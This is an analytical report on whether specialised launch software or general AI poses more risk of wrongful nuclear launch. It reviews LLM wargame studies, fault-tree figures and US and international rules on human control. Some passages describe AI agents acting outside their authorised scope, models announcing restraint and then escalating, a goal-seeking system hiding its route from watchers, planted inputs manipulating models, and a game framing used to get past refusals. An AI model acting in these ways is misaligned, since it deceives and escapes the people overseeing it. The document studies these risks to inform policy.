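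Specialised launch software has no knowledge outside its inputs. A launch program connected to the Russian radar in 1995 could not have learned that Norway had announced its research rocket. A general model with access to diplomatic messages might have found the notice. Some evidence suggests that such models bring in outside knowledge without being asked to. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight language models crisis scenarios written for an unnamed state and then filled in the name of a real one. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

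A model may have the relevant knowledge and still not use it well. Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had language models play Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, regardless of what had happened earlier (League and Dawson, 2026, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). A model that repeats history like this is ignoring its inputs, which is arguably worse than having too few.

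A launch program also has no basis for questioning its task. Unless a programmer has provided for such cases, it cannot treat an attack of only five missiles as suspicious, as Petrov did, or take account of a peace treaty signed that morning.

Finally, fixed-rule software behaves identically every time, which makes it much easier to test because engineers can reproduce faults. But a flaw will also produce the same wrong answer in every copy whenever the same conditions return, whereas a second officer might notice what the first one missed. Language models are less consistent. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

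That variation is a weak safeguard, because a launch decision based on one run would depend partly on luck. Repeating the run and requiring the results to agree would remove some of the luck, but not a bias that every run shares.

### Why general AI might still be worse

Engineers can read a short program, list everything that can reach it, and sometimes prove that it meets its specification. The program also will not acquire new abilities. Nobody can give any of these assurances for a large language model. A state that insisted on automated launch could therefore put tighter bounds on specialised software than on general AI, though the limits of proof and testing would still apply.

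General systems may also gain access that nobody granted. The comparison's figure of 1 in 10,000 reflects where people installed the assistant, but an agent that can write code, find passwords and use other programs may change that figure by itself. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, including break-ins at other organisations. A physically separate launch network would be much harder to reach than a company's servers, but many systems that supply leaders with information are outside that network.

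An AI system needs no access to launch systems to persuade officials. If it advises them every day, its outputs can come to reflect which arguments they accept. An AI Frontiers article doubts that leaders would follow such advice on nuclear weapons against their own judgement, and mentions that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. This objection is reasonable for a president who knowingly consults AI, but weaker where AI output reaches leaders unlabelled or through their staff. The same article reports that leaders in the United States and Pakistan have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

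A deeper problem is that the multiplication treats the assistant's errors as random, so that only a few happen to lead towards a launch and people catch nearly all of those. If a system pursued a goal that a launch would serve, its actions would not be random. It might try many routes, and the route that got furthest would tend to be one that the people watching could not see. The last two factors, the share of errors that lead towards a launch and the share of those that people miss, would then rise together. The calculation would fail in the same way as one that treats two sensors as independent when they share a fault. No public evidence shows that any AI system has tried to bring about a nuclear launch, but an assessor who relies on the figure of 0.0001 has assumed that none will.

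Software can also raise the risk of war when it works as intended. Oliver Guest, writing for Rethink Priorities, roughly estimated that 45 per cent of the added risk from specialised AI comes from systems that could help a state find or disable its rival's weapons, and 30 per cent from delegated launch authority. The first group of systems does not launch weapons, but a state that fears losing its missiles may fire them first. The argument here does not cover a deliberate first strike, because that is not a wrongful launch as defined here. Guest also assumed that no transformative AI would arrive, so his estimates exclude the systems that worry the other side most.

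### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have studied how general AI might fail in this setting by having language models play national leaders or their advisers. None of the models could launch anything, so the results cannot show how often an error would lead to a real launch order. They are better evidence of how readily models recommend nuclear use and how much this depends on the set-up.

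*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, all long since superseded.

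All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps, even when the simulation began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 in the peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of actions, which still came to 1.2 per simulation. The rate was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once explained a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." The gap suggests that this training matters a great deal, but GPT-4-Base was never a product, so its rate is a poor guide to systems that militaries would buy.

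In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike.

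On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model intended, and the opponent was not told that the escalation was an accident.

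In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 |
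| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

Strategic nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

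GPT-5.2 is the clearest warning for anyone who tests such systems. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. A tester who had run only the open-ended games might have certified it as cautious. (The deadlines came with particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the stories may account for part of the change.)

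Two other results are relevant to the case for fearing general AI. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but once it was choosing nuclear options, its actions usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it. Players had to submit an announcement and an action separately, which encouraged deception, so the result is evidence of what models can do when deception is advantageous, not of what they do unprompted. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic strike on the same turn, which shows that a general model can express doubt about its task without changing what it does.

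Newer models have since replaced all three, as Payne expected. His results record how three systems behaved in one game, and other researchers have questioned what the game measured.

Some of the confusion is over the headline number. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats, while the paper reports that the two sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games and that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent. Both figures are shares of games, not of decisions, and the average game involved about 31 choices. If a model had only a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, and the choices were unrelated, 47 per cent of games would still include nuclear use.

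A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the accident rule. It counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and criticises Payne's totals for including their results among the models' own actions. The objection is serious for the figures on strategic war, since accidents produced two of the three cases. It matters less for the figures on tactical use, because accidents changed only about 7 per cent of all moves, though some of them may have pushed a game into tactical use.

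The scoring probably matters more. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win had good reason to escalate, and the score did not count civilian deaths.

League and Dawson's own games support the same conclusion. They put two nuclear-armed states into a crisis over a disputed border, with AI players who set their own aims and could propose any move. The players found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, may cause the escalation.

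The researchers ran each version only a few times, do not name the models, and say they can't tell whether the missing objective or the free choice of moves made the difference. If they are right, the result is reassuring about chatbots but less so about military software, because commanders do give systems objectives, including ordinary ones like "settle the dispute on our terms".

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts are not in the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models reveal little about how human leaders would act. That objection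 applies to using the games to forecast wars between states, but not here, where the models are the subject.

Jensen and colleagues asked each of eight AI models to recommend one of five responses to a crisis, listed in random order, with no opponent and no score. They collected about 380,000 answers across the study's four nuclear topics. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, most of which now have successors.

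Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Models recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. This combined rate averaged 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference need not be bias, since states differ in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three models, by at most about 8 percentage points.

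*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an experiment in which details that look irrelevant can matter much more than they seem to. Nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

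GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each launched in at least 68 per cent of runs under every condition. Launch rates for the other models varied widely. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its own side was so far ahead that a launch was pointless, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Telling it to reason only in English, the language it was already working in, raised that to 93 per cent.

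These studies make it hard to give a single rate at which "AI" would recommend nuclear use, because the rate depends on the objective, the deadline, the language and the wording, often more than on which company made the model. This supports the claim that general systems fail unpredictably. It also means that a reassuring result from one set-up does not carry over to another, so an assessor has to test the exact version, instructions and data the military would use, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

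### When a general model feeds a launch program

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that militaries already use such models to support decisions. A state could withhold launch authority from a language model and still build a dangerous combination. Suppose a specialised launch program requires a radar warning and an intelligence assessment that an attack is likely, and a language model writes the assessment. The model's output would then help to trigger a launch, even though only the chain as a whole has launch authority.

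Each part then loses what had limited its risk. Engineers could bound the launch program's risk because it had a few known inputs, but the model takes in reports, messages and news, any of which an enemy might plant. According to AI Frontiers, AI must be able to resist such manipulation before it can be trusted with nuclear decisions, and this has proved very hard to achieve. The model's errors also used to pass through people, but now they go straight to a program that acts on them.

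The risk the combination adds depends on the model's role. The figures below start from the launch program's 0.05 wrongful launches a year and, as in the fault tree, one serious false alarm a year.

| Role of the general model | Assumed error | Wrongful launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.05 |
| It must also agree before the program launches | It wrongly agrees half the time | 0.025 |
| It replaces the second sensor | It wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 10 | 0.1 |
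| It can trigger a launch by reporting an attack | It does so wrongly once a year | 1.05 |

A model that can only block launches reduces wrongful ones even if it is unreliable. But it may also block a real retaliation, which weakens the state's deterrent. The larger risk is that officials treat the model as a substitute for people. In the fault tree, people stopped 99 in 100 wrongful launches, so replacing them with a model that stops half would let through 50 times as many.

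The third row assumes that the model's errors are independent of the radar's, which is optimistic. If the model can see the radar warning while it writes its assessment, a false alarm may lead it to rate an attack as likely. One false alarm can then defeat both checks, which is a common-cause failure. A designer can reduce the problem by withholding the warning from the model, but the assessment then leaves out the most urgent evidence.

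More likely, a person would stand between the model and the launch system. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials who come to rely on a model's advice may follow it with little thought, which in effect leaves the model in charge. The cadets in the West Point experiment changed an estimated 8.3 per cent of their answers to match wrong AI advice. If people in the illustrative comparison let through that share of the assistant's dangerous errors instead of 1 per cent, the assistant would cause about 0.0008 wrongful launches a year. The launch program would then be 60 times as dangerous as the assistant instead of 500 times.

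A general model can also affect launch software by helping to write it. An independent team that rebuilds and checks the code, as the US Air Force requires for critical software, has some chance of catching a planted or accidental fault. But if that team checks the code with the same model, it and the developers may miss the same fault.

### Which is the greater danger

Specialised launch software is more dangerous than general AI when it is switched on, needs no further human decision, and relies on inputs that a single fault can corrupt, while the general AI systems around it only advise people who have other evidence and time to check. Under those conditions the ratio could be well above 500, and making the general AI more capable would hardly change it.

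The ratio shrinks if the launch program is rarely on. If a state activates it for about four days a year and its error rate stays the same, it causes 0.0005 wrongful launches a year, only five times as many as the assistant. But those would probably be days of crisis, when false alarms are more dangerous, so the real reduction would be smaller.

General AI is the greater danger where no software has launch authority, which is the case in most nuclear states as far as the public record shows. On the comparison's figures, the general AI assistant a state already uses poses more risk than a launch program it might install if the chance of installation is below 1 in 500. Once a launch program is installed, an assessor should no longer discount its risk by that chance.

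General AI also becomes the greater danger when it can act on other systems without approval, when the same model shapes what every adviser sees, or when there is reason to think its errors are not random. None of these conditions requires the model to have launch authority, and a routine upgrade can bring about any of them. If a ministry lets an assistant that previously only drafted text send messages and run programs, its earlier assessment of which system is more dangerous no longer holds, even though the launch software is unchanged.

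## Laws and military rules on automated launch

Whether a state may give software launch authority depends partly on its own laws and military rules. Several governments have promised that people will control their nuclear weapons, but these promises differ a great deal in what they forbid. An assessor can compare them by asking four questions about each rule:

1. Does it cover only the launch, or also warning and the choice of targets?
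2. Does it cover any automation, including old fixed-rule programs, or only "AI"? If only AI, how does it define the term?
3. Does it bind anyone, or does it state a policy that the government can change when it likes?
4. Who checks compliance, and what can they do about a breach?

Each rule can be tested against three imaginary programs. The first is a fixed-rule trigger that a leader would switch on in advance, like the disputed version of Perimeter. The second is a trained model that merges satellite and radar data into one picture of an attack. The third is a model that proposes nuclear targets. A rule against "AI launching nuclear weapons" may cover none of these, despite seeming to cover them all, because the trigger may not count as AI and the two models don't launch anything.

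### American rules before 2026

The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, contains the broadest American commitment. It requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning stage, and the commitment applies to any automation. But the review does not specify which actions are critical, or whether an officer must check a model's output against the sensors before passing it on. A president can also drop the policy, and no outside body checks that the military follows it. The Trump administration does not appear to have published a replacement review.

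In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework for AI in national security that prohibited using AI to remove humans from nuclear launch decisions. The framework instructs government agencies, so it has more force than the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. An assessor would need to confirm that it still applies, since the Trump administration has replaced much of Biden's AI policy.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, applies to the whole Pentagon. The 2023 version requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so fixed-rule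 software can qualify. It does not cover a model that merges warning data, because such a model is not a weapon.

The fixed-rule trigger might also be exempt from the senior review. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator has selected the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous and exempt from the review, even if software controls when it fires. This exemption makes sense for a homing missile whose target a pilot has just picked. But nuclear planners choose targets long before a war, so a lawyer could argue that a trigger is semi-autonomous if it controls only when to launch at them. That argument goes against the directive's purpose, but the definitions do not clearly exclude it, and the directive has no separate rule for nuclear weapons.

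According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The Pentagon said in 2026 that the directive needs updating, so a supplier who claims to comply with it should specify which version.

Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also mentions the checking of messages from commanders, so it extends beyond the launch itself. Although it is part of a statute, it states a policy and does not ban any particular system. It also applies only to AI. (Anyone citing it should give the year,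 because the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the draft act for fiscal 2027, has its own section 1638, on phishing-resistant logins.)

A stricter proposal had failed in 2023. Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, wanted to deny federal money for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or chose targets for one, without meaningful human control. Their bill did not depend on a definition of AI. It also counted control over when a weapon is used as part of human control, which would have made it harder to defend a trigger that decides only when to fire. A spending ban has some force of its own, because American officials break a separate law if they spend money without Congress's permission.

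### The Senate committee's ban and its rivals

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar ban in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly act that sets American defence policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would allow these technologies to apply other lethal force only with appropriate levels of human judgment. The Arms Control Association calls the nuclear ban categorical, so this exception apparently does not apply to it.

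Because the ban covers autonomy as well as AI, it could apply to a trigger that follows fixed rules. But the word "decision" leaves a gap. Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand would have relied on responses that people had chosen beforehand. A defender of such a system could argue that the president made the decision by switching it on and that the software only carried it out. To close this gap, a clause would have to require a person to order the launch after evidence of an attack had arrived.

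Other parts of the draft would help an assessor even where the ban does not apply. Covered systems would have to record how they selected targets and let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. If those reports covered warning software, they would begin to fill the gaps in the public record of false alarms. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

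Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a rival bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a week before the committee finished its draft. It would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets, which the committee's ban does not cover. It would also forbid AI in the "execution" of a launch. This wording avoids the problem with "decision" because the ban would apply regardless of when the president decided.

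However, Gillibrand's bill covers only AI, as defined in a 2020 statute. The statute describes systems that perceive their surroundings, automatically analyze those perceptions to build models, and use the models to work out options. A trigger that compares four sensor readings with fixed limits and tests whether a line is dead arguably does only the first. It might therefore escape Gillibrand's ban because it would not count as AI, and the committee's because a person made the decision in advance.

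Her targeting ban could also be difficult to apply, because "selection" may mean only the final choice of a target or may include drawing up the list from which an officer chooses. If only the final choice counts, a model could propose every target in a war plan as long as a person signed the plan.

The bill might regulate AI in nuclear warning but would not ban it. It counts any use related to NC3 as a "high-consequence" use of AI. Before the Pentagon could deploy such a system, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it met certain requirements. These include realistic tests, a record of known failure modes and clear procedures for overriding the software. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. In extraordinary circumstances the Pentagon could instead notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment.

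The bill would require each high-consequence system to have a named person in charge, with suitable training and the "authority and practical ability" to override it. These conditions resemble the five tests of human control described earlier but are weaker. The person must have information that explains the software's output, where technically feasible, but need not have any evidence that does not come through the software. The bill also sets no minimum time for a check.

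The drafting also leaves a gap, because a use counts as high-consequence only if the defence secretary designates it. He must designate certain uses, including nuclear targeting and launch (which another section of the bill bans outright), but he does not have to designate NC3 as a whole. A secretary could therefore choose not to designate the model that merges warning data.

A third proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), covers unmanned weapons that lose contact with their operators. It would bar such a weapon from going on to attack targets that no authorised operator had previously selected. This rule is sensible for drones, but it would not stop a system like Perimeter from retaliating, since planners would have selected the targets years before. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of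 artificial intelligence* describes another Senate bill, S. 4113, which would bar AI from executing a nuclear launch.

### Where the ban stood in December 2026

The committee's ban was still a proposal at the start of December. The committee had approved the whole draft act by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Gillibrand voted against it, along with Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, who had also proposed rules on military AI. The vote was on a bill of more than a trillion dollars, so it is weak evidence of their views on the nuclear clause.

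The draft went to the full U.S. Senate as *S. 4784* (2026) on 15 June. In July the House narrowly passed its own version, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. BillTrack50 dates the withdrawal of the motion to take up the bill to 23 July. Leaders of the two armed services committees then worked on a joint text. Their talks were unfinished on 28 November, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, and they were still finalising the text when Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

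If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again. Even if it passes, negotiators could first remove the nuclear clause or narrow it to cover AI but not "autonomy".

Even a ban in force would work only if the executive branch obeyed it. War on the Rocks argues that Congress cannot legally compel a president to follow its statutes and must rely on its control of funding, oversight and ultimately impeachment. It adds that the Trump administration has rejected or ignored limits in the previous year's defence act. Secrecy also makes enforcement harder, because very few people outside the military could find out what a launch program does.

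The table applies the American rules and proposals to the three imaginary programs.

| Rule | Fixed-rule launch trigger | AI that merges warning data | AI that proposes nuclear targets | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Forbidden | Allowed with a human in the loop | Allowed with a human in the loop | Policy statement |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Needs senior review, unless it counts as semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not covered as a stand-alone program | Binds the Pentagon |
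| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Probably not covered | Should not weaken safeguards | Should not weaken safeguards | Policy stated in a statute |
| Markey-Lieu bill, 2023 | No funding | Not covered | No funding for a weapon that selects targets without human control | Never passed |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Not banned | Not banned | Under negotiation |
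| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Probably not covered | Needs senior approval if the secretary designates it | Forbidden, at least for the final choice | Not passed |

### Is there really no guidance?

US government guidance on the launch itself already existed in 2025, in the Nuclear Posture Review, section 1638 and the Air Force's software manual. The manual required an authorised person to start any signal that brings a weapon closer to use. The Federation of American Scientists therefore overstated the gap on launch when it wrote that year that it had found no US government guidance on where AI may be used in NC3.

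As far as the public record shows, the claim still holds for the earlier stages. None of these documents specifies whether a trained model may merge infrared and radar data, how often it may be wrong, or whether its output may count as one of the two confirmations that dual phenomenology requires. The review's promise about "informing" the president comes closest to such a rule, but it does not require evidence that bypasses the model. Classified rules may settle some of these points, so an assessor with the necessary clearance should ask for them before concluding that no rule exists.

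### What other nuclear states have declared

Most other nuclear states have published more about who may order a launch than about what software may do.

Britain's Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 that human political control of the country's nuclear weapons would continue at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. The promise is not limited to one stage of the launch chain, but "political control" is vague enough that a prime minister who switched on an automatic trigger in a crisis could claim to have exercised it.

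Under French law, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. France's clearest commitment to human control is a 2022 joint statement with Britain and the United States, not a national rule about software.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, also leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It does not mention AI or Perimeter. Arguably, a president who activated Perimeter before an attack would have made the decision that the doctrine requires.

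In November 2024, Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China does not appear to have written this into a published law or doctrine. Its long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first limits when it may launch, but does not cover whether software could order a retaliation.

India's 2003 nuclear doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, controls that country's nuclear weapons. Neither state appears to have published a national rule on AI or automation in the launch chain. The lack of a published rule does not show that either state uses such software or has decided against it.

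North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. The law does not specify how this would happen, and "automatically" may refer to standing orders to officers rather than to a machine. Still, it is a rare published law that appears to require a launch when the leadership is attacked.

### Why civil AI law does not help

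The best-known AI laws do not apply to launch software. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, so only its launch software could fall under the exemption. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence.

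The reasons for these exclusions are legal as well as political. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act describes public international law as the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Exempting defence therefore did not mean the EU had found military AI to be safe.

The AI Act would probably not cover a trigger that follows fixed rules, even without its military exemption. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems based only on rules that people wrote for automatic execution.

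The Act's strictest duties for AI models would miss a small trained model as well. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A rough rule for the training effort of a simple neural network is six calculations per learned number per example. For a launch model with a million learned numbers and a billion training examples:

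6 × 10⁶ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁵ calculations

This is less than a billionth of the threshold. The model also would not qualify as general-purpose, because it does only one job. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose training effort as a rough measure of a model's capability, so no threshold of this kind could identify programs with launch authority.

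Civil law can still apply to general-purpose AI that a military buys. If a company sells a large language model to the public in Europe, it must meet the AI Act's duties for that model even if a defence ministry later becomes a customer. The ministry may then receive safety documentation for a model it uses to summarise intelligence reports, for example, but it would have to demand equivalent evidence itself for launch software built only for military use.

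## International commitments and how they could be checked

No treaty forbids a state from giving software launch authority. Nuclear-armed states have instead made political promises, which a government can drop without breaking international law. The wording of these promises still matters because it determines what other states can object to. Two of the hypothetical programs from the previous section help compare the promises: the fixed-rule trigger that a leader switches on in advance, and the trained model that merges warning data.

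### Joint statements from 2022 to 2024

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They repeated it at the UN in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), pledging human control over, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Like the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the promise covers the warning stage and is not limited to AI. On a natural reading, it rules out the fixed-rule trigger and requires people to control the merging model, though it doesn't specify how.

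France was also speaking for the Trump administration, so the 2025 statement is good public evidence that the administration kept this part of Biden's nuclear policy.

In February 2023 the US State Department tried to extend the promise to other states by publishing a political declaration on military AI for them to endorse. The first version included a nearly identical nuclear clause, but the revised version of November 2023, which more than 50 states went on to endorse, left it out. The US may have dropped the clause because most of those states have no nuclear weapons, so it would have changed little for them. Russia and China endorsed neither version.

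China made its own commitment on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this wording. It is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, so a model could merge all the warning data without breaching it. As in the Senate committee's ban, the word "decision" also leaves a gap for a trigger that a leader switches on in advance.

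### The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

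Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would be a major military action by any definition, but merging warning data or raising the alert level might not be. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a leader who switches on an automated trigger before a crisis has been involved in whatever it does later.

The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His remark covers all AI, but Xinhua attributes it only to him and does not mention military use. Xinhua does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

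The two accounts do not contradict each other, since governments choose what to publicise after a summit. But until both governments publish the same words, as they did in 2024, an assessor should treat the understanding as one official's description of a conversation. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, when they could publish a joint text.

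### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. In it, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means the demand also covers old software that follows fixed rules.

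The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks them to tell other states voluntarily how they do this, as far as national security allows. None of this is binding, even though the Assembly used the word "demands". Mexico told the other delegations that the resolution would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, so no body was set up to check compliance.

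The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the other 22 of the UN's 193 members had no recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the nine nuclear-armed states.

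India abstained. China and Pakistan did not vote no, but the UN's summary names only the opponents, so they may have voted yes, abstained or been absent. Egypt complained that the nuclear-weapon states had turned their backs on Mexico's efforts to find common ground, which suggests that China did not support the text.

### Why states that accept human control voted no

France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The objection has some basis, because the text mentions benefits for disarmament but not for detecting false alarms. Australia and Switzerland had the same complaint but voted yes, so the objection does not fully explain a vote against.

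A better explanation may be that the three did not want the UN to supervise how they keep their promise. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) concludes that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. The United States came close to saying so about a companion resolution on military AI in general, when it called attempts to settle AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" (Bjertén and Varella, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, 2025). This explanation fits France and Britain less well, since neither voted against the companion resolution.

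Russia gave different reasons, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It said the subject belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and called the resolution premature because states have no agreed definition of AI or of human control.

Russia is right that definitions matter, as the American bills in the previous section show. But the Assembly's main demand covers all nuclear command systems, so it doesn't need a definition of AI, though it does need a definition of human control. Switzerland supported the resolution but thought it neglected what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically.

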